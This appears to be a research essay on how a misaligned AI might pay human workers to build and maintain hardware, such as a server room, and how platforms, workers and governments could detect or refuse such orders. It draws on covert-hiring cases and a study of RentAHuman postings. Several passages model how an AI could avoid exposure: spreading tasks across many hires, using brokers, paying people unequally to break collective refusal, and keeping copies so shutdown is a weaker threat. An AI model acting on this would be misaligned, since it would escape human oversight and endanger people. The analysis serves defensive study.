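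| Refuses | 20% | 17% of the Amsterdam students would not write the message |
| Tells someone who can act | 20% | 5 of the 26 Amsterdam students who would not write it also reported the experimenter |

Multiplying the four probabilities in the table gives each worker's chance of completing all four steps: 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If the 11 workers behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.998^11, or about 2 percent. Even if every probability in the table were 50 percent, that chance would be only about 51 percent.

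The four events don't have to happen in this order, though. Most of the Amsterdam students who reported the experimenter had first done what he asked, and a worker can report a strange job without ever thinking of AI. If 20 percent of workers notice something odd and 10 percent of those report it for any reason, each worker has a 2 percent chance of reporting, and the chance of at least one report rises to about 20 percent. Defenders would therefore do better to ask workers to report any suspicious job than to ask them to look out for AI, though this would also bring in many more false alarms.

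A refusal hinders the AI much less if the worker doesn't report it. By the table's figures, each worker has a 1 percent chance of refusing because they suspect an AI is involved. The AI can then hire someone else, unless the work needs a rare skill and word spreads among the few people who have it.

The calculation assumes the workers are independent, but they may all read the same forum, where a single post could raise or lower everyone's suspicion.

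### Skilled and risky work

These experiments are most relevant to small, ordinary errands, because a courier, like a Mechanical Turk worker, does a short job for a stranger. The risks still differ, since nobody in Christin and colleagues' study had to give a customer their home address or enter an unfamiliar building.

Electricians and laboratory technicians should be better safeguards, because they know what a normal job looks like and many have a licence or a reputation to lose. They usually need to discuss the work before starting, which gives them more chances to notice that the customer doesn't understand the site. A worker may also refuse a dangerous job for safety reasons, whoever the customer is. In the salary experiment, the researchers' statistical model predicted that older and more experienced people would be especially reluctant to follow the AI rather than the human.

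Higher pay could offset some of this caution. The Mechanical Turk workers who best understood the risk were more likely to take part once the price rose, and a contractor who needs money and has no other work may respond the same way to a few thousand dollars. But a dollar is far less than a contractor's fee, so the prices in that study can't show how much money would overcome a contractor's caution.

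Expertise also helps only if there is something wrong to see, and in ordinary installation work there may be nothing. The low estimates in the worked example are therefore probably more accurate for the server room than the 50 percent figures. They are probably too low for work that is obviously dangerous or illegal, though none of these experiments shows by how much.

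## What hidden employers have got paid helpers to do

Experiments on obedience involve small tasks and little risk. Governments and criminal gangs have come much closer to what a misaligned AI would need, by paying people to do risky or illegal work while hiding who wanted it done or why. These cases show what a hidden employer can pay people to do and how such schemes end. They are less useful for judging how often the schemes work, because the public seldom hears of one until somebody gets caught.

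### Laptops hosted for North Korea

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to earn money for the state under false or stolen identities. Some claim to live in the United States, where a company that hires a remote worker usually mails a laptop to the worker's home and expects it to connect from there. These workers need someone in the country to receive the laptop and keep it online. Prosecutors call a home full of these machines a laptop farm. Much as in the server-room example, the helper plugs in computers and looks after them for someone far away.

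Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her homes in Minnesota and Arizona. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. From October 2020 to October 2023 she hosted laptops for monthly fees and passed on the workers' pay. She became so busy that she hired two assistants (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*). Prosecutors put her total fees at $176,850, which is about $4,900 a month and about 1 percent of what the scheme earned.

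According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme deceived 309 American businesses. In October 2023, agents searched the woman's home and seized more than 90 laptops, which she had labeled with the company and identity that went with each. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Prosecutors alleged that Chapman knew the workers were foreigners living abroad. Michigan Public (2025) reported that she told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved, and that her lawyers said she did not at first understand how serious or illegal the work was. These claims could all be true. Chapman was willing to do plainly dishonest work, so her employers may have hidden only who they were.

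A second network placed workers at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Kejia Wang, its manager in the United States, supervised at least five other people, who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. The six of them received nearly $700,000, an average of just under $117,000 each. Wang took part knowingly. He travelled to China twice to discuss the scheme, and the people he met included a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

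Other hosts earned much less for work that could lead to prison. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, rented out false identities and places to keep a laptop, and had about 79 computers in at least three American laptop farms. The FBI agent David Booth traced Didenko's payments and reported in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* that one host in Virginia received 16 payments through an online payment service between February and December 2023. They totaled $2,030.53, or about $185 a month.

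### Saboteurs hired by message

Since 2022, Russia has paid people across Europe to carry out sabotage, often after finding them on messaging apps. The most detailed count is in *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. It lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 known perpetrators. The incidents ranged from putting up posters to arson and blowing up a railway line.

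About 95 percent of these people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive. Nearly all of those who supported the Kremlin also wanted to be paid. People who travelled to another country for a job typically received a few hundred euros, while committed supporters took on more ambitious attacks and often got several thousand.

Recruiters often began with a simple task for very little money, then offered more serious work for higher pay. In the Palermo experiment, by contrast, students refused more often after a second demand. The two findings may not conflict, because the saboteurs had weeks or months to get used to the work, and people who quit after the first job are unlikely to appear in a list of perpetrators.

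The helpers varied widely in how much they knew. Eleven were under 18, and recruiters often misled young people about who the client was. Of the 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views, 25 knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Recruiters also made up reasons for jobs. After one hired arsonist failed, recruiters offered a reward in a white supremacist channel for attacking the same house and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there.

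The work was often poor. In September 2024 a network sent two pairs of people to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. The second pair, who had travelled from Spain, failed to set it alight. The network also sent another man to assess the damage. A distant employer may therefore have to pay for an inspection as well as the job, and so may an AI if it doubts a worker's photographs.

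### Parcels and money

In a reshipping scam, criminals buy goods with stolen credit cards and send them to someone who answered an advertisement for work at home. The helper, or "mule", repacks each item and posts it abroad. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) analysed records from seven websites that organised this work between 2010 and 2015. On the busiest site, 881 mules handled 5,996 packages in nine months, an average of just under seven each.

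One site promised its mules $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no evidence that any mule received the promised pay. Operators usually cut off contact after about 30 days, around when the first paycheck was due. One mule asked about his pay on his second day and again on days 30, 35 and 36, and kept reshipping packages in between. An employer that can make a believable promise may therefore get a month of unpaid work, although it then has to find new people every month.

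The delivery company's website looked genuine, and most mules seem to have believed they worked for a real business. Some became suspicious when post office clerks asked where they had got their shipping labels, and others kept the goods. Authorities had closed three of the seven sites by the time of the study, but others were still running.

Hao and colleagues estimated that reshipping scams brought in $1.8 billion a year. That figure is uncertain because they worked out the number of victims from the overlap between two sites, and only three cardholders appeared on both. One more cardholder on both sites would have lowered the estimate by a quarter.

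Money mules pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, and often lose money themselves. Hao and colleagues describe an earlier study that found 177 advertisements for mules on 80 job boards in seven weeks. Another study they describe suggested that recruiting mules was the bottleneck in online fraud, because thieves could steal account details faster than they could find people to move the money. According to Recorded Future's *The Business of Fraud*, American authorities acted against more than 2,300 money mules in 2020, up from about 600 in 2019, though the increase could reflect more enforcement as well as more mules.

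### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had believed they were taking part in a prank show. Men posing as producers had recruited them separately over the previous weeks and paid them to play similar tricks on strangers. Aisyah told an Indonesian diplomat she had received 400 ringgit, about $90, and had thought the liquid was something like baby oil.

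Malaysia's police chief did not believe the women. He said they had gone straight to wash their hands and must have known the liquid was toxic. But Huong went back to the same airport two days later, where police arrested her, and it is hard to see why she would have returned if she knew she had killed someone. No court decided whether the women knew. Prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019, and Huong pleaded guilty the next month to the lesser offence of causing injury.

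Airport cameras filmed the attack, and police arrested both women within three days. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. If the women were telling the truth, the rehearsals had made a strange request seem routine by the day of the attack.

### Abusive jobs on an early freelance site

Hidden employers can also hire on public job sites. Customers needed only a valid email address to register on Freelancer.com. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted there between 2004 and April 2011 and read a random sample of 2,000. They judged 29.2 percent of the sampled jobs abusive and could not tell what another 5.4 percent were for.

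"Abusive" mostly meant work that broke the rules of other websites, such as creating fake accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or sending spam. The largest group, about 16 percent of the sample, was jobs to manipulate search results. These jobs were much less serious than arson, and few workers would have faced prison for them. The true share of abusive jobs may differ somewhat from 29.2 percent, because Motoyama and colleagues could seldom see the details of jobs meant for one particular worker and counted them as legitimate.

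Workers were easy to find. When Motoyama and colleagues posted 15 such jobs themselves, they received 228 bids. Many of the abusive job descriptions stated exactly what the customer wanted, so workers could understand the task without knowing who the customer was, and the market could operate in public for years.

### The cases compared

| Case | Scale | Pay to helpers | What helpers knew | How long it ran | Exposure |
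|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's laptop farm | 309 American companies | $176,850 in fees | Allegedly that the workers were abroad; she denied knowing about North Korea | 3 years | Search of her home, which held more than 90 laptops |
| Wang's network | More than 100 companies | Nearly $700,000 among six people | The manager knew a North Korean was involved | About 3 to 4 years | Searches at eight locations, which found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices |
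| Sabotage in Europe | 151 incidents, 172 known perpetrators | From very small sums to several thousand euros | From nothing about the client to everything | 4 years and continuing | Arrests, camera footage and long investigations |
| Busiest reshipping site | 5,996 packages, 881 mules | Apparently nothing | Most seem to have thought the job was real | At least 9 months, with about 30 days per mule | Records reached researchers working with the FBI and postal investigators |
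| Kim Jong-nam | One killing, two women | About $90, by Aisyah's account | A prank, by their account | Weeks of preparation | Airport cameras |
| Freelancer.com | 29.2% of sampled jobs | Often cents per item, sometimes a few dollars | The task, but often not the customer | 7 years of data | None needed, as customers posted openly |

Defenders can probably learn the most about an AI's server room from the laptop farms. The work was physical, lasted for years and needed little skill, and most of the contact was remote. Helpers also accepted ordinary sums. Chapman's fees came to about $59,000 a year, which an AI with a modest income could match.

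### What led to exposure

Using the same helper repeatedly was convenient but increased the risk of exposure. Chapman was reliable and already knew the work, so laptops accumulated in her house until one search uncovered dozens of jobs. Her address also connected separate operations. According to the Justice Department, in autumn 2023 one of Didenko's customers was unhappy with the laptop farm in Virginia and told him to send a computer to Chapman instead. The reshipping sites reduced this risk by replacing helpers every month, though apparently they did so to avoid paying them rather than to evade the police.

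Physical work leaves evidence in places that investigators can search or film. Gerut reports that Chapman deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned of the raid, but she could not get rid of the laptops. The women in Kuala Lumpur acted in an airport full of cameras. In France, a camera recorded a man sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe. An AI might also erase its messages, but the racks and cables would still be in the rented room.

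Payment trails helped investigators prove cases and find more people. Booth matched Didenko's payments to hosts in several states, including one payment of only $8. He also had court-authorised access to Didenko's emails and chats, which contained a spreadsheet of about 871 identities. Investigators could follow these trails only because they already suspected Didenko. Small regular payments to strangers are too common to arouse much suspicion by themselves.

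Informants rarely appear in these accounts. Reshipping mules who went unpaid complained to the operators, though not necessarily to the police, and Chapman's two assistants did not stop her. But helpers who work together can identify one another after an arrest, and about 90 percent of the saboteurs in ICCT's count acted with at least one other person.

Some attempts failed before the helpers could do any harm. The North Korean workers linked to Chapman tried three times to get jobs at two American government agencies. The agencies stopped the attempts because they checked applicants more thoroughly. Hundreds of companies with ordinary checks let the same group in. Three attempts are a small sample, but they suggest that a careful customer check can work when the helper does not intend to refuse.

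Investigations that exposed hidden employers were often slow. Both laptop networks ran for about three years before searches broke them up. An investigation that slow would catch an AI long after its server room was running, so it would help mainly by cutting off repairs and leading people to the machines.

### Cases nobody caught

Known cases over-represent schemes that failed, because most of the evidence comes from police and courts. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, more than twice ICCT's total for all of Europe over four years. Some of the German incidents may not have been sabotage, or may not have been Russian, but investigators rarely identified the people responsible.

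Incidents can take months to discover. ICCT's first count, which ended in the summer of 2025, had 110 incidents. By February 2026 researchers had found 29 more from the same period, so the first count had missed at least 21 percent. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, similarly suggests that many efforts to hire people through Telegram never come to light.

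Relying on court records makes hidden employers look more likely to be caught than they are, and probably more careless too. A host who kept two laptops in a cupboard and stopped after six months may never appear in those records.

The cases are also biased in the other direction, because court records rarely mention people who ignored the first message. Nobody can tell how many people Chapman's recruiters approached before her. The cases show that some people will do this work for money, but not what share would. Motoyama and colleagues largely avoided both problems by sampling ordinary job listings, but they covered only minor abuse and could not see postings that the site had deleted.

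### How an AI would differ

Human managers can handle only a limited number of helpers at once. Wang supervised at least five people, and Chapman needed assistants to keep up. An AI that kept good records could write to hundreds of people individually and remember what it had told each of them. It would then have less reason to depend on one overworked person and let evidence accumulate in that person's house.

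Hiring more people also gives more people the chance to report. If each worker has a 2 percent chance of reporting, as assumed earlier, going from 11 workers to 110 would raise the chance of at least one report from about 20 percent to 89 percent. To keep that overall chance from rising, dividing the work into ten times as many jobs would have to cut each worker's chance of reporting to about 0.2 percent. The equipment would also still be at one address, however many people helped install it.

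In many of these cases the police could not arrest the employer, just as they could not arrest an AI. Eight people indicted in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and the North Korean suspects in Kim Jong-nam's killing left Malaysia within hours. Officials in Moscow who hire saboteurs have their government's protection. A misaligned AI may have no such protection, and if investigators trace an order to the computers it runs on, the owner of those computers can switch it off. The threat of being switched off would be much weaker if the AI had copies elsewhere.

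An AI would also find some of the human methods hard to imitate. The men who hired Aisyah and Huong met them and rehearsed with them. Friends helped recruit many of the young saboteurs, and some Ukrainian refugees were contacted by people they had known before the war. An AI would start without such personal ties, so it might achieve less through messages alone than these cases suggest.

Brokers could make up for part of this disadvantage. Didenko had already found the hosts and dealt with customers by chat, so an AI could use a broker like him as easily as a person could. But a broker's records can expose everyone who uses him.

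## Why workers might keep supplying an AI against their common interest

Nearly all of Russia's ideologically committed saboteurs knew whom they were working for and still wanted to be paid. People who knew or suspected that their customer was a misaligned AI might also take its money, even if refusing together would leave them all better off, a situation economists call a collective-action problem.

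### The cost of one task

Suppose an AI offers $100 for a task that adds one in ten million to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the worker values their own life at $10 million, the extra risk costs them $1, so they gain $99 by accepting. But the same risk falls on everyone else. For eight billion people who value their lives at $10 million each, the total cost is $8 billion.

These inputs are all assumptions, and the added risk is the least certain, because nobody can measure how much one delivery contributes to a takeover. But the result for the worker would hold even if the assumed risk were much too low. A selfish worker would benefit from the job at any added risk below 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the assumed figure. If they could have earned $90 elsewhere in the same time, the job is worth only $10 to them, and the limit falls to 1 in a million.

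Now suppose that a million workers each accept one such task, and that every task adds the same risk.

| | One worker accepts | A million workers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Wages paid by the AI | $100 | $100 million |
| Added chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | About 9.5% |
| Expected cost to each worker | $1 | About $950,000 |
| Expected cost to eight billion people | $8 billion | About $7.6 quadrillion |

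Each worker gains $99 from their own decision and loses about $950,000 from everyone's decisions together.

Refusing looks even less worthwhile to a worker if someone else would probably take the job. If the chance of that is 99 percent, a refusal lowers the risk by only one in a billion, which is worth one cent to the worker. But it is worth $80 million to everyone combined, so "someone else will do it" is a poor excuse even when it is almost certainly true.

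The calculation assumes that workers are completely selfish, and most people aren't. A worker who gave a stranger's loss one fifty-millionth as much weight as their own would count the $8 billion as $160 and turn the job down, at least if nobody else would take it. Workers who take the job therefore probably do so more because they don't believe in the risk than because they are selfish. Nobody tells them how much the job adds to the risk, and even if someone did, one in ten million would feel like zero.

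The AI also needs to hire only the people who worry least. RentAHuman's hand-waving video drew 7,500 applicants. If an employer drew as many and 99 percent dropped out on learning who it was, 75 would remain. That is enough for a small crew, though few of them might live near the job.

An AI could also break up a boycott by paying people different amounts. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) describes a "divide and conquer" scheme from earlier economic research, in which a planner ranks people and pays each one enough that they would act if everyone ranked higher did and nobody ranked lower did.

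Suppose three electricians fear being blamed for helping an AI, but less so if colleagues help too. The AI might have to pay the first $1,000, the second $500 and the third only $100. It would need to know roughly what each would accept, and the later ones would have to believe that the earlier ones had agreed.

### Dependence as a restraint on the AI

Some economists and lawyers are more hopeful about an AI that needs people. They argue that if it profits from what people produce, it has a selfish reason to keep them alive and working.

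Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence as a self-interested ruler. It cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they own. In one version it is too strong to punish and people cannot flee. It can seize everything at once, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them lightly enough that they keep working. It will choose to tax if

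δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets from seizing everything, T is the tax it can collect each period, and s is what it gets in each period after a seizure. Its patience, δ, is the value it places on a unit of income next period compared with one now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes rather than seizes if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with backups and no natural lifespan to be patient.

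Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. It cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so if people produce only enough to live on, it may have to pay in advance for more. Thompson took this idea from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

The protection is limited even if the model is right. Thompson accepts that the ruler might be a rational slave owner, who feeds and educates people only because that raises their output.

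A more basic weakness is that an AI's patience protects people only while they are hard to replace. An AI with good robots could seize the mines and run them itself, which would raise s. In the example, raising s from 10 to 30 raises the patience needed from about 0.67 to 0.86. Once s passes 40, seizure is the better choice for the AI at every level of patience, and a more patient AI gains more from it.

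Thompson also treats humanity as a single player. This matters much more when the AI buys goods than when it steals them, because each worker gains by selling, while nobody wants to produce goods that will be stolen. Trade is the good outcome in Thompson's model, but an AI could also use trade to get the machines that let it do without people. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) points out that a new AI starts with no power and must first get resources from people, perhaps by trading with them. At this stage, the AI has the strongest reason to trade fairly, and trade also does the most to end its dependence on people.

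### Trade under law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law, a company can switch off or retrain a misaligned AI at any time, which gives the AI a reason to attack first. With enforceable contracts, the AI could pursue its goals through trade instead.

In an illustrative game, a surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 points and ends the game, while each round of trade earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001 points, more than a surprise attack at the start would have earned.

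This total values future income as much as present income. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds were needed, but this is true only of a very patient AI. If each round is worth δ times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. If a round lasts a day, the AI must value income a year away at about 80 percent of income now; if a round lasts a year, it must value it at 99.94 percent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the payoffs are only schematic, so these thresholds are not predictions but illustrate how much the result depends on patience.

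The game must also have no fixed last round. An AI building its own robots might know roughly when it would stop needing people.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the long run if human labor becomes worthless to AI systems, but they give a reason it might keep its value. An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them to maintain its servers, because the chips it would use to steer a repair robot could do something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. They do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

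The computer scientist David Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that machines might not bother to hire people, even where both sides could in theory gain, because people are unreliable and troublesome to employ.

Peace could also come on terms that are bad for people. In an earlier version of their article, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect to end up with 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. But if the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, people could expect only 4 percent from a war and might accept any settlement that gave them slightly more.

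Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion about trade. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will trade away at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. If it could produce 95 percent as much alone, people would get at most 5 percent of resources, however capable the AI was. They would then be better off than before AI only if AI had made resources in human hands more than 20 times as productive. Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people as it improves, but accepts that new human tasks might keep appearing.

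Market prices may restrain AI systems a little. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to their own ends. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, which encourages agents to do their jobs. But it also raises the risk of a disaster for everyone, and that risk reduces the return on honest work more than it reduces the reward for diversion. Pinter found little diversion, but used parameter values suggested by AI models, which are not a very independent source.

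### Institutions that need people

Human institutions may treat people well for similar reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Duvenaud and others, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI took over this work, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens.

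Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that competition could push firms and states to replace people even if AI systems faithfully followed instructions. He said people have been protected so far because "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

North Korea is a difficult case for this view, because its government needs its people's labor and treats them terribly. Duvenaud's own explanation is narrower than his slogan, since he thinks Western states granted freedom and private property because these were the best way to achieve growth. Being needed may therefore protect people mainly when freedom makes them work better, and it is doubtful that freedom makes someone better at carrying servers into a rented room.

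Automation would also make refusal less effective, because fewer jobs would depend on people. It would make refusal less likely too, because a worker who had lost other work would gain the full $100 the AI pays, instead of $10 more than they could earn elsewhere. In the earlier calculation, this raises the largest risk a selfish worker would tolerate from one in a million to one in 100,000.

### From private refusal to collective refusal

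Workers can be indispensable as a group but have no bargaining power individually. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A coalition that controlled the supply could avoid this.

Workers have formed such coalitions before. In 1974, union members at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, protested General Pinochet's coup by refusing to repair jet engines for the Chilean air force. The engines stayed at the factory for about four years, until someone took them away one night in 1978. The workers had rare skills, worked in one place, and knew who owned the engines. People whom an AI hired separately through a gig site would have none of these advantages.

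Even a skilled and well-organised group can lose a strike if the employer has replacements. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running. An AI may find it harder to replace specialists because it has no military personnel to call on.

A credible public warning could help by making the danger believable and showing each worker that others have heard about it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that solving a collective-action problem often takes a critical mass of people willing to cooperate. Students in the Palermo experiment refused more often when they sat with others who refused. But the warning would have to name particular kinds of work, because few people would give up wages over a general statement that AI is dangerous. Duvenaud cautions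 that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War.

A government could encourage the first workers to refuse by promising to replace their lost pay. Paying $100 each to a thousand workers would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the harm in the example. The hard part would be checking claims, because anyone could say they had turned down a job from an AI.

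Professional duties could make refusers harder to replace. If every licensed electrician had to turn down certain jobs, the chance that someone else would take a refused job might fall from 99 percent to 50 percent. In the example, one refusal would then be worth $4 billion to everyone instead of $80 million. Such duties would not cover movers or couriers, who need no licence.

Rewards for reporting work best when the worker already has good reason to be suspicious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. An AI might have little money to collect, so the public would probably have to fund the rewards. Suppose a worker who reports a customer loses a $100 job and is rewarded only if the report is right. A worker who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the customer is an unauthorised AI would need a reward of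 more than $1,000. The reward would have to exceed $3.3 million for a worker who has noticed one odd feature, since the chance in that case was estimated earlier at 1 in 33,000.

How well a penalty deters people also depends heavily on their odds of getting caught. If the chance is 1 in 100, a fine must exceed $10,000 to outweigh a $100 gain. The North Korean laptop farms helped a heavily sanctioned state earn money, yet one host took part for about $185 a month despite the risk of prison. Harsh penalties can also silence a worker who realises too late whom they have been helping, so a law against such work should protect people who come forward.

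*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research which found that regulation, markets and self-organised communities can each solve some collective-action problems, but none can solve them all. Workers' own AI assistants could make collective refusal harder or easier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that an assistant loyal only to its user may favour the selfish choice, which here means taking the $100. The same assistant could also help workers who doubt a customer find one another and agree to refuse together.

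## Recognising AI-originated orders on freelance platforms

A freelance platform can collect more information about a customer than any one worker can. If an AI hired movers, an electrician and a network technician through the same site, each of them would see one ordinary job, but the site would have records of all three orders, along with the customer's payments, messages and past activity. Its operator could detect a pattern in these records without relying on anyone to turn down pay or file a report.

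### What to look for

A platform has to decide which orders it wants to find before it chooses a test. A posting is automated if software submits it without a person filling in a form, as when a cleaning firm's script posts the same job every Monday. That order isn't AI-originated, because a person decided to hire a cleaner. Unauthorised orders are the AI-originated orders that no responsible human approved.

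AI agents can operate a website through a browser, so an order they place that way may look as though a person typed it.

It is even harder to tell whether a person approved an order, because nothing in the order shows it. In February 2026 an account on RentAHuman posted seven software and design jobs under the names "Cursor Agent" and "User". Cursor is a coding tool. The postings would have read the same whether a developer had authorised them by telling the tool to find help or the tool had acted without the developer's knowledge.

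A test for harmful content doesn't show whether a person or an AI placed an order. A human fraudster can post a harmful job, and an AI can order forty pallets of cable that nobody wanted without harming the driver who delivers them.

### The study of 303 postings

Independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar looked for signs of automation in job postings on RentAHuman for their paper *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They downloaded the 303 postings that were public on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch. They call their study the first measurement of a marketplace where AI hires people.

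The site gives each customer an identifier that depends on how they connect. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary website. Another 52 came through the site's programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests directly. The remaining 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. The last two groups make up the 99 "programmatic" postings, or 32.7 percent of the total.

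Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound because software can also use the website. That is reasonable for automated postings, but the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on AI-originated orders. As Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge, a person can choose a job, write the text and send it through the programming interface. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?* overlooked this and concluded from the same figure that AI agents seemed to be initiating around a third of the jobs.

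Many of the programmatic postings may have come from developers trying out a new site. The share of postings that were programmatic was about 39 percent in the launch week and 24 percent afterwards.

Mehta and Deshkumar then looked for evidence that software had produced these postings. One sign was timing. About 42 percent of programmatic postings followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17 percent of those from the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three names, including "Claude". A person could hardly fill in a form 20 times at that speed. But the website had more postings overall, so flagging every gap under a minute would have caught 41 programmatic postings and 34 from the website.

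Another sign was repeated wording. Mehta and Deshkumar scored how similar the titles were from 0 to 1 and grouped those above 0.7, which produced 55 groups of near-duplicates. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because any firm that often hires for the same work will reuse its text.

They also found postings that seemed to collect results automatically. An account called GroundAssist asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer that opens it. Mehta and Deshkumar took this as a sign of automation, since a human customer would have no use for such a link. They are probably right, but the link would have taken workers to their own machines and could not have returned any results. The mistake suggests that software wrote the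 posting, but it doesn't show that the operation worked.

### Abuse and the seven rules

Each researcher separately read all 303 postings and marked those relevant to security. They sorted these into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email and phone accounts for $12 to $15 each |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings for $60 an hour |
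| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached for $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with 500 places |
| Login codes | 1 | Help with one-time codes for $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link for $3 to $5 |

Some of these jobs are plainly dishonest, while others only resemble something a criminal might want. For example, the agent Clawdia posted a job asking someone to meet a man in Barcelona at an exact time with a cold soft drink. The researchers marked the posting as security-relevant, though most customers would not expect such a request to count as abuse.

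Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven screening rules, made of keyword searches and simple thresholds, and applied them to the same postings.

| What the rule looks for | Postings flagged | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 18 |
| Login codes or ways past a login check | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
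| Many places at low pay | 35 | 34 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

Mehta and Deshkumar present the rules as a minimum and expect careful posters to get around them, although a single false alarm looks impressive. They found no sign that the site was doing even this much at the time. Postings that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords had stayed up throughout.

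### Problems with the result

Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the postings they had just finished labeling, which made the test easy. They wrote the rules after labeling, which kept the rules from influencing the original labels, and they say this prevented circularity. But it also meant they knew which postings the rules had to catch, so only new postings could show how well the rules work.

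The rules also affected the final labels. Two postings that one researcher had considered borderline became abuse cases after the rules flagged them, so two possible false alarms were counted as correct detections. Mehta and Deshkumar also did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms, although a platform's reviewers would still have to deal with them.

More seriously, the paper's counts are inconsistent. The six classes contain 35 postings, or fewer if the two postings that belong to two classes were counted twice. Yet the rules reportedly caught 51 abuse cases. The rule for many places at low pay accounts for 34 of these, but at most 30 classified postings could have matched it, because five (the four identity proxies and the request for login codes) offered only one place each. The missing cases may be in the researchers' data, but the paper doesn't describe them.

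Several other figures conflict:

- The text gives 50,953 applications and a table gives 29,953. The table's three channels add up correctly, so the larger number is probably the mistake.
- The paper says that 295 of 303 postings, or 97.4 percent, were wholly or partly filled. The 295 are in fact filled places, out of 12,049 on offer, which is about 2.4 percent. A table puts the share at 0.8 percent.
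- Fourteen postings that required someone to be on site appear as 8.3 percent of the total, but 14 of 303 is 4.6 percent.
- The researchers disagreed on 24 postings and report an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance) of 0.86. With 24 disagreements, the score could hardly exceed 0.84, and would be about 0.72 if 17 percent of postings were abusive.

The last of these still leaves fairly good agreement, and the application count is irrelevant to detection. But the gap between 35 and 51 affects the main result, so the rules' performance should be treated as unconfirmed.

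Even if the counts are right, 303 postings are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. One false alarm among 252 harmless postings is 0.4 percent, but a true rate as high as 2.2 percent is consistent with that. The paper's claim of less than 2 percent false positives appears to refer instead to the share of flagged postings that were harmless, which was 1 in 52.

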